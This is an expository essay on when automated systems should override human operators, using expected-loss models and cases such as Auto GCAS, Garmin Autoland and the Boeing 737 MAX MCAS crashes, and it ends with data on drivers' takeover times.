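| Explaining each change in automation | The system's opacity | The employer can still reuse the data |
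| Right to contest a reading | Misclassification | Somebody has to keep the reading |
| Regular practice at hard decisions | Loss of moral skill | Practice may add work when the operator is already busy |

Processing data on the device and deleting it are the most reliable protections because they don't depend on an employer keeping a promise. Designers need to choose them early. Pfister (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* for including privacy and other human values in a system's initial requirements.

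Keeping this data out of disciplinary decisions matters for safety as well as privacy. Operators who expect to lose their job over a reading have a reason to hide tiredness, avoid doctors or fool the sensor. For the same reason, confidential reporting schemes in aviation give pilots some protection when they report their own mistakes. Such protection can't be absolute, since an employer has to act if someone repeatedly drives while exhausted and refuses help.

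Deleting the data makes it harder for operators to exercise their right to contest a reading. One solution is to give the operator the only copy for a limited time. A driver accused of falling asleep could then produce the recording as evidence, without managers having access to it to assign blame. A court might still order the driver to hand it over.

Contesting a reading can also be dangerous if it cancels the warning. Toll's procedures let a driver continue the shift without pulling over if they are certain that an alert was false. But drivers may be just as certain after a lapse they didn't notice. It would be safer to require a break after every alert and let the driver contest the record afterwards.

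## When should a machine take control without asking?

Under the principle of human-centred automation, the operator must have final authority. A machine may inform, warn and advise, but it may not act without the operator's approval. Billings (1991) set out this principle for airliners in a report for NASA, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*.

One argument against letting a machine take control without asking is that the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight. US regulations grant the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that duty, and a pilot whom a machine can overrule still has the duty without the authority. Machines also fail, often unpredictably if they are digital, so somebody has to notice the failure and carry on without them. Billings argued that automation that bypasses operators leaves them out of the loop when it fails. Some emergencies are also ones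 that no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that disabled a DC-10's hydraulic controls before its crash landing at Sioux City in 1989. People can reason by analogy when nothing in their experience fits.

Billings allowed for exceptions to the principle, accepting that a machine might take command in situations defined beforehand, provided the operator could easily override it. He also advised designers not to stop pilots from exceeding normal operating limits in an emergency "without truly compelling reasons". The dispute is therefore about which situations justify a takeover, and whether the operator must always be able to override it.

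### Warning the driver or acting

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine sometimes has to act without permission, because people have limited abilities and may have very little time. Their examples come from driving. In the first, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver has not braked. A computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The analysis makes four assumptions:

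- The computer may misjudge the traffic or fail to recognise what the driver is doing.
- These two kinds of error are statistically independent.
- Once the computer decides to warn or brake, the warning or the brakes work.
- The driver may not respond to a warning.

Suppose the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing. The chances of preventing an accident are then:

warning = a × b × d

automatic braking = a × b

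Here a is the chance that the computer detects the danger, b the chance that it detects the driver's inaction, and d the chance that the driver responds to the warning. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.8, a warning prevents about 74 percent of accidents and automatic braking about 93 percent. Braking is always at least as good as a warning on this measure, because d cannot exceed 1.

False alarms are equally likely whether the computer warns the driver or brakes automatically, but unneeded braking is more harmful than an unneeded warning because another car may hit the braking car from behind. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but waiting makes warnings less effective than it makes automatic braking, since the driver needs time to react to a warning.

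In the second example, the driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer infers the driver's intention, perhaps from frequent glances at the side mirror. Its possible responses include "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through the resistance, and "hard protection", which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

| Scheme | What has to happen to prevent a collision | Cost if the lane was clear |
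|---|---|---|
| Warning | The computer is right and the driver heeds it | Annoyance |
| Soft protection | The computer is right and the driver gives up the manoeuvre | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | The computer is right | The driver cannot make a safe lane change |

Hard protection again prevents at least as many collisions as the alternatives. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a scheme that doesn't need the driver's cooperation is no less effective when the driver refuses to cooperate. The result is a good argument against the view that machines should never take over. But Inagaki and Sheridan don't weigh the accidents prevented against the downsides of unneeded interventions, so designers can't use their equations to decide when a takeover is worthwhile.

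Drivers also accept some kinds of takeover more readily than others. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan review, the computer made no errors, and drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

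### The rejected take-off

An engine failure during take-off leaves even less time for discussion. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. According to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and begin slowing the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Stopping too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

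Inagaki's model assumes that the sensor can give false alerts, that the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and that the loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. It compares the expected loss after an alert under different ways of assigning the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

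An expected-value analysis that Sheridan and Parasuraman published in 2000 covered only the accuracy of decisions, according to Parasuraman and Byrne (2002). Inagaki's model also includes time. Under this model, the machine takes over the task when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available, even if that person would decide well with longer to think.

Designers could instead make the pilot's decision easier. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies with little time to spare. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better. However, Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between pilot and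 computer. The pilot's authority is also more formal than real with the new display, because a pilot with one second left can hardly check the advice before following it.

The best division of authority also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. It compared automation that waited for approval, automation that acted unless vetoed, and automation that acted and then informed the operator. Acting unless vetoed finished the emergency procedure fastest on average, while acting first gave the operator the least mental workload. These results depend on how reliable the modellers assumed people and machines to be.

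### Calculating a threshold

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how the likelihood of danger and the consequences of a false alarm affect whether a machine should act without asking. Suppose an alarm has sounded, and either the operator decides what to do or the machine acts at once.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is real | Varies |
| q | Chance that the human fails to avert a real danger | 0.3 |
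| m | Chance that the machine fails to avert it | 0.02 |
| r | Chance that the human acts on a false alarm | 0.1 |
| L | Loss from the accident | 100 |
| C | Loss from an unneeded intervention | 5 |

The expected losses are:

human control = pqL + (1 − p)rC = 30p + 0.5(1 − p)

automatic control = pmL + (1 − p)C = 2p + 5(1 − p)

The two expected losses are equal when p is about 14 percent. Above that, automatic control has the lower expected loss, so the machine should act even though most of its interventions may be unnecessary. But if an unneeded intervention is as bad as the accident (C = 100), the threshold rises to about 76 percent. A machine therefore needs much stronger evidence to shut down an engine close to the ground than to brake on an empty road.

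The time available to the operator affects the threshold through q. The original threshold of 14 percent falls to about 5 percent if the operator has so little time that q rises to 0.9, and rises to 60 percent if the operator has plenty of time and q is 0.05. The take-off model shows the same pattern, with the case for automatic control becoming stronger as the aircraft approaches V1.

As with overload, p may be low even with a good sensor if the danger is rare. If a danger arises on one occasion in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99 percent of dangers but gives a false alarm on one safe occasion in 1,000, p is about 9 percent. That is too low to justify a takeover in the original example. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 safe occasions raises p to about 50 percent.

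### Limits a pilot can push through

Aircraft makers have had to choose between soft and hard protection for the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. In modern fly-by-wire airliners, computers process the pilot's commands before they reach the control surfaces, so software can enforce these limits. The pilot still steers, but the computers may block commands that would exceed them.

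Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, according to Airbus (2023), its computers restrict pitch, bank, speed, the angle of the wings to the airflow and the load on the structure. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) gives the load limit as 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity, although with a safety margin the structure could probably withstand about 3.8 g. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, and Airways sums up Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain". As the pilot approaches a limit, the aircraft gives warnings and the controls become heavier, but the pilot can exceed it by pulling harder. The pilot can also switch to direct control.

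Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the US pilots' union, wanted Airbus to add a button for overriding the load limit. One press would allow 3 g and a second 3.5 g. He argued that overloading the wings is better than hitting a mountain. John Lauber of Airbus replied that the extra load could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that there were no data for training pilots to use the button. He also argued that hard limits help pilots to escape from terrain, because they can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling. Meanwhile, the aircraft applies full thrust. It also retracts the speed brakes, which the crew near Cali forgot to do. Lauber said that aircraft lose less height this way than when pilots control the manoeuvre by hand.

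Both sides could cite a near-disaster in 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The dive exceeded 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, but the crew regained control and landed in San Francisco. Evans saw this as a triumph of rugged Boeing design. Lauber answered that an Airbus would have given up height to maintain speed before the aircraft went out of control. A single accident cannot establish whether soft limits, which preserve a means of recovery, save more lives than hard limits, which may remove the need for one.

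The overall safety record also can't show whether limits should be hard or soft. Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, which supports having limits. But these aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, and Airbus counts the 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection.

The threshold calculation can include soft protection. Suppose that operators who have time to respond cancel 80 percent of unneeded interventions before they do harm. Suppose they also wrongly cancel 10 percent of necessary ones, always with fatal results. With the other values unchanged, the scheme with the lowest expected loss is:

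| Loss from an unneeded intervention | Operator decides | Machine acts, operator can override | Machine acts, no override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p below 3% | p from 3% to 29% | p above 29% |
| 100 | p below 35% | p from 35% to 89% | p above 89% |

On these assumptions, an operator's ability to override the machine is most valuable when a false intervention could be disastrous and the evidence of danger is good but not conclusive. It has little value when the operator has no time to use it. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) doubts that a driver could assess and correct automatic emergency braking within a few seconds.

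An override also has to stop the machine from counteracting the operator. In 1994, during an approach to Nagoya, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to descend without properly cancelling it. As Inagaki explains, the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and applied a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

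### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the probabilities well for the emergencies that matter most. Billings observed that pilots so rarely need to exceed an aircraft's limits that evidence for either hard or soft protection is difficult to find. Researchers can estimate q in simulators, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

This is a serious objection to quoting one precise threshold, but a weaker argument for leaving control with the operator, because that choice also assumes something about how well people will respond. Designers can use ranges instead. If q is between 0.1 and 0.5 in the original example, the threshold is between about 36 and 9 percent. Automatic control is then better when p is clearly above 36 percent, and human control when it is clearly below 9 percent. Between those values, the designer needs better evidence or a takeover that does less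 harm when it is wrong.

The probabilities may also change once people know that a machine will step in. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if cars performed every safety action automatically, so carmakers there designed emergency braking to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki replied that drivers gain nothing by relying on a system that acts only for a few seconds in an emergency, unlike cruise control, which lets them relax for long periods. This argument is plausible, but it is based on drivers' incentives rather than measurements of how they drive.

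Sensors and alarms can fail together, which makes mistaken takeovers more likely. Suppose a takeover requires two sensors to agree, and each gives a false reading on one occasion in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million occasions. If one false reading in 20 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a shared software fault, both will be wrong about 50 times as often. A mistaken takeover can also do more harm when the bad data that triggered it guide what the machine does next, as happened with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

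Designers can reduce the risk of a faulty machine overruling the pilot by using different kinds of sensor and by withdrawing automatic protections when the system can no longer support them. Airbus says that its normal protections survive any single failure but that some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. The crew must then fly with less protection, or none, while dealing with those failures. Keeping the pilot in charge does not solve the problem either if the pilot relies on the same faulty readings as the machine.

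Expected loss also leaves out the value of authority itself. If two systems caused the same number of accidents, operators could still reasonably prefer the one that lets them decide, especially if they will be blamed for the result. A designer could account for this by counting every takeover as an additional loss. In the original example, adding a loss of 5 per takeover raises the threshold from 14 to about 29 percent. But someone who regards authority as a right would reject trading it against accidents at all.

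That view is more convincing when people risk only their own lives. An airline pilot holds authority largely for the sake of the passengers, and Billings himself justified it by the pilot's responsibility for their safety. The same reason supports a takeover that would clearly save them. An unconscious pilot is not making a decision that a machine could overrule, and one who ignores a ground warning may not be making one either. This is the argument for systems such as Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter aircraft up at the last moment. A conscious pilot who deliberately resists the machine may know something that its sensors do not, so the case for letting the pilot override it is much stronger.

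## How have automatic takeovers worked in service?

Auto GCAS, which pulls up fighter aircraft that are about to hit the ground, has saved at least 13 F-16 pilots since 2014, according to its maker. Garmin Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot, has done so once in a real emergency. Boeing's MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people. All three systems move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, but they differ in what triggers them, what they do and how the pilot can stop them.

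### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with NASA and the US Air Force. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's research programme, told Air Force Magazine that six different warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots often ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

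The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System therefore flies the recovery itself. Burns and Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. Satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before take-off.
2. The software scans the map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
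3. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up.
4. It compares this path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the calculation.
5. If the path is about to touch the terrain, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Earlier systems relied on height above the ground, but the height needed for a recovery depends on speed and dive angle. In a simplified case, with constant speed and the wings already level, a 5-g pull-up loses this much height:

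height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos θ) ÷ 4]

Here v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the dive angle. At 600 miles per hour, the aircraft loses about 800 feet recovering from a 30-degree dive and 2,800 feet recovering from a 60-degree dive. At half that speed, it loses a quarter as much. A system that always acted at 1,000 feet would act too late to prevent a crash in a fast, steep dive and would interrupt a slow, shallow one unnecessarily.

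Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the training flight of one student the system saved. The student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student had woken up or the system had acted until they watched the cockpit recording.

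### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second means it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, practise dogfights and keep close formation.

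Preventing collisions comes last because real danger is rare, and a system that pulled up whenever the danger was uncertain would mostly interrupt safe flights.

Engineers ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what pilots would consider interference. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests showed that an automatic recovery feels like a nuisance if it begins more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. An aircraft at 600 miles per hour covers about 1,300 feet in that time, and this margin also has to allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

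Sources differ on exactly when the system activates. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives 1.5 seconds, while Burns gives 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of remaining reaction time. Either way, the pilot has little or no time to communicate with the system about the takeover.

Pilots at first insisted on being able to override the system completely, and the test team let them. The team changed its mind because moving the stick in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude, according to Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests and is quoted by the aerospace research centre NLR. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled up harder, reaching 7 g and levelling off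 much higher than the automatic recovery would have.

A pilot can still cancel the recovery with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing forward with 19 pounds of force. The design thus combines hard and soft protection, because the pilot can help the recovery or deliberately stop it but can't weaken it by accident.

Before the Air Force fielded the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence of reliability, but if the tests were representative, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95 percent confidence.

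### What test pilots thought of it

Fifteen test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because of its ability to avoid false alarms (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). They also valued its reliability in tests, a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training, and the two arrowheads (chevrons) on the head-up display that move together as an automatic pull-up approaches.

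Most of the pilots in Koltai's paper accepted level 7 on the ten-step automation scale, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, even though their profession values independence. Experience probably explains part of this. Eleven pilots drew graphs of how their trust had changed, and they tended to start with too little trust and end with slightly less than they thought the system deserved.

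Their answers also suggest two ways the system could lose some of its benefit. Several pilots thought it would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves, so they might switch it off. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they flew, and one had already flown lower and felt more comfortable doing so. The chevrons could encourage lower flying by showing pilots how close to the ground they can go, so the test pilots argued over whether the display should be on by default.

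All of these pilots had helped develop or test Auto GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their answers too favourable. The interviews also took place before the system entered service. Mark Ruddell, an Air Force safety engineer, has since said that ordinary pilots used to object to a computer flying their aircraft but now ask him when they will get the system. He had spent years promoting it, but his account fits the test pilots' experience.

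### What counts as a save

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the latest figure, saying that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s.

*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety, who gave an older, higher count of 15 people saved. The figures are compatible because they cover different aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots saved in F-16s, and adding the pilots in three F-22 incidents gives 15.

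Those F-22 incidents show how much judgement goes into the count. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center counts all three as saves but Lockheed Martin counts only one:

| F-22 incident | What happened | Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | A warning sounded and the disoriented pilot recovered without a takeover | Save | Not confirmed |
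| Alaska, 2020 | The software pulled the aircraft out of an inverted dive at about 600 mph | Save | Save |
| Pacific, 2021 | The software took over in a dive while the pilot searched for another aircraft | Save | Not confirmed |

The F-22 version enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets and doesn't scan the terrain, so dropping below that altitude doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft was about to crash. The 2016 incident is also an example of a successful warning rather than a successful takeover.

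The evidence is clearest when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two such cases in 2020, in which the pilots would almost certainly have died without Auto GCAS. A few cases like these show that the system saves lives, but not how many it saves on balance.

The public totals leave out unnecessary activations, activations that created a new danger and crashes that happened despite the system. A needless pull-up might only spoil a practice attack, or it might put the aircraft in the path of another. The totals also don't show whether pilots take more risks because they have the system. If a pilot flies lower because the aircraft has Auto GCAS and the system then prevents a crash, that counts as a save, even though the pilot might never have been in danger without it.

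In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and the count has already passed ten. The forecast may have been too low, some of the pilots counted as saved might not have crashed without the system, or pilots may be flying differently.

Rates per flying hour would help to separate these explanations. Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician whose review revived the programme after 2003, had to collect flying hours himself because an earlier analysis had not included them. Kevin Price of the Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions in the US F-16s that carry it. If so, crash rates should be much lower after installation than before, and that comparison would be better evidence than a list of saves.

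### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Autoland takes control for the rest of a flight rather than for a few seconds. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed it for emergencies such as the only pilot on board collapsing. A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure.

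Garmin Autoland picks an airport and plots a route that allows for terrain and bad weather (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). On the way, it broadcasts messages to air traffic control and other aircraft. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A conscious pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, as Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged, chose an airport near Denver, and announced "pilot incapacitation" and that the plane would land in 19 minutes.

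Both pilots were conscious, but the broadcast reported incapacitation as a fact. Loss of pressure is a good reason to prepare for incapacitation, because people without oxygen at that height can typically think clearly for only about five to ten minutes.

The pilots chose to leave Autoland on while they monitored the flight, ready to take over. Their company's stated reasons were cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The decision was reasonable, but the design made them choose between letting Autoland do everything and losing its help in the middle of an emergency.

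The false announcement seems to have done no harm in this case. Another pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller still described the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. Closing the airport made sense whether or not the crew was awake. But in another emergency, a controller who believed nobody was conscious might not try to pass on a warning the crew could use. An accurate announcement would have been "Automatic landing, condition of crew unknown."

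By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded real-world activation. That flight shows that the system can complete the whole sequence in difficult weather. It is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, since one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Garmin's certification tests are much better evidence of reliability.

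The flight also did not test whether Autoland can detect an incapacitated pilot. Loss of cabin pressure triggered the system, and two capable pilots were ready to correct it. They might have landed safely by hand, so it is not clear that Autoland prevented an accident.

### One pilot in an airliner's cockpit

Recognising incapacitation would matter much more if airliners flew with fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of long flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. In 2025 the study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, researchers could not sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

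A rule of thumb in aviation medicine indicates how much the second pilot contributes. Doctors have traditionally accepted a risk of sudden incapacitation of about 1 percent a year, which is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation is critical during only a tenth of the flight, and that the other pilot then fails to take over one time in 100. The chance of a fatal accident from this cause is therefore:

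1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion per hour

With only one pilot on duty, a machine would have to detect the collapse and wake the resting pilot. If every undetected collapse led to a crash, meeting the same target would require the detector and the returning pilot together to fail in no more than one case in 1,000. That assumption is pessimistic, because the autopilot would keep flying and the resting pilot would eventually return. But a limit of one failure in 1,000 is demanding for sensors that may misread a drowsy or motionless person.

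Suppose a detector checks the pilot once a minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It would then give one about every 170 hours, or about 6,000 false alarms for each real incapacitation. Waking a colleague that often may be acceptable, but diverting the aircraft would not be.

Even a perfect detector would replace only part of what the second pilot does. The European researchers were also concerned about fatigue in the pilot left alone, grogginess in the one who has just woken up, toilet breaks and the loss of cross-checking. A detector that confirms a pilot is awake doesn't detect whether the pilot has entered the wrong altitude.

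### How MCAS caused two crashes

Boeing designed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the 737 MAX handle as regulators required, not to take over in an emergency. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

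MCAS acted only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed a steep angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but it used only one on each flight. Once triggered, MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor reading was still high. Each new activation could push the nose further down.

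On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after take-off, when the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The bad readings also set off a stall warning and made the pilots' speed and altitude displays differ, so the crew had several apparent problems to diagnose at once.

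Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It regarded a false activation as a version of a fault that pilots already knew, in which the tail moves without a command, and assumed that they would begin to respond correctly within about four seconds. Pilots had learned to respond to that fault by cutting off electrical power to the tail. But the fault was usually continuous, whereas MCAS stopped and started. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted automatic tail movements, but it did not stop MCAS.

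After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots to use the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off, and the crew used the switches. They could then move the tail back into position only by turning a wheel by hand, and they could not turn it against the force of the air. The wheel was harder to turn because the engines were still at take-off power and the plane had sped up. The pilots switched the electrical power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

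The 737 MAX first crashed about 17 months after it entered service. Thousands of uneventful flights had not revealed how dangerously its software would respond to a failed sensor. This is another reason for caution about Autoland, whose record includes even fewer cases of a fault in the system itself.

### What separates the successes from the failure

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Garmin Autoland | MCAS before the crashes |
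|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted recovery path about to touch mapped terrain | Button, pilot inactivity or loss of cabin pressure | High reading from one airflow sensor, with flaps up and autopilot off |
| Action | Rolls level and pulls up at 5 g | Flies to an airport, lands and shuts down the engines | Moves the tail to push the nose down |
| How the pilot can stop it | Paddle switch or a firm push on the stick | Disconnect the autopilot | Column switches interrupt it; cut-off switches disable it |
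| How control returns | Automatically, once the aircraft is clear | When the pilot disconnects it, or after landing | The pilot keeps control of everything else, but MCAS can act again after five seconds |
| Public record | At least 13 pilots saved | One safe landing | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

The most important difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS is the effect of a mistaken activation. A mistaken Auto GCAS recovery usually takes the aircraft away from the ground and ends within seconds, whereas a mistaken MCAS activation pushed the aircraft towards the ground shortly after take-off and could repeat until it crashed. Auto GCAS can also do harm, for example by climbing into another aircraft, but its designers ranked avoiding such harm above preventing ground collisions in their requirements.

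The systems also act on different evidence. Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position, its motion and a terrain map, and intervenes only when a crash is almost certain. MCAS could activate on a high reading from one sensor, even when the other sensor contradicted it. The expected-loss argument for acting without permission would allow only a mild intervention on such weak evidence, one the pilot could easily reverse, but MCAS's intervention was powerful and persistent.

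F-16 pilots know that Auto GCAS exists, see its chevrons and can stop it with a single switch. The Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening before they could choose the right switch to counter MCAS. The right to override the machine does not explain the difference between the two systems' records, because Auto GCAS has a good record even though it locks the pilot out of some controls, and the 737 crews had two ways to counter MCAS.

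The three systems differ in too many ways to tell how much each feature contributed, but Boeing's repairs to MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, address the same weaknesses. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree significantly. It acts only once for each high reading and can't move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also train for it in a simulator.

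A closer comparison is the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the night before the crash, when it had the same sensor fault but a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. That crew used the cut-off switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The override worked only because the pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, found the right response in time.

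## Can an operator take back control in time?

The pilots who saved the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed had time to work out what was wrong, but a driver whose car reaches the limit of its automation may have only a few seconds. In experiments, drivers act on average a little under three seconds after an alert, but some take much longer, and many act before they understand the situation.

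### From alert to action

When the automation hands back control, the driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do and act. Researchers can time the driver's eye, hand and foot movements, but they have to infer when the driver understands the traffic from signs such as the first look in a mirror. They have no separate measure of the decision.

The next table combines three sources. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) timed drivers' first movements in a simulator. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and provides the average time drivers took to act. Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues, in research for German insurers, measured how long it took 90 percent of heavily distracted drivers to complete each step.

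| Step | Average | 90 percent of distracted drivers | Distance covered by then at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (eyes start to move) | About 0.5 s | Not measured | – |
| Look at the road | Under 1 s | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1–2 s | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Act (brake, steer or switch off the automation) | 2.7 s | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| Check mirror and speed (a sign of understanding) | – | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

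The experiments used different tasks and alerts, so the rows are not one driver's timeline.

Zhang and colleagues pooled average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A driver who takes back control slowly may therefore be using the time available.

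Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take back control. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so people who have practised in a simulator probably respond faster than someone whose car has never failed before. Age had no consistent effect.

Conditions that slowed the average driver also increased the differences between drivers. A system designed around the average will therefore fail more people when conditions are difficult. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly point out that some drivers take much longer than the average and that collisions come from these outliers.

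A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second. Suppose an alert sounds when the car is 200 metres from a stationary car, and the driver can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, stopping takes 33.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 79 metres.

- A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has travelled 91 metres and stops 30 metres short.
- A driver who was holding a phone and needs another 1.33 seconds hits the car at about 50 km/h.
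- A driver who needs 5 seconds hits it at about 90 km/h.
- A driver who needs more than 6 seconds hits it at full speed.

### Hands on the wheel

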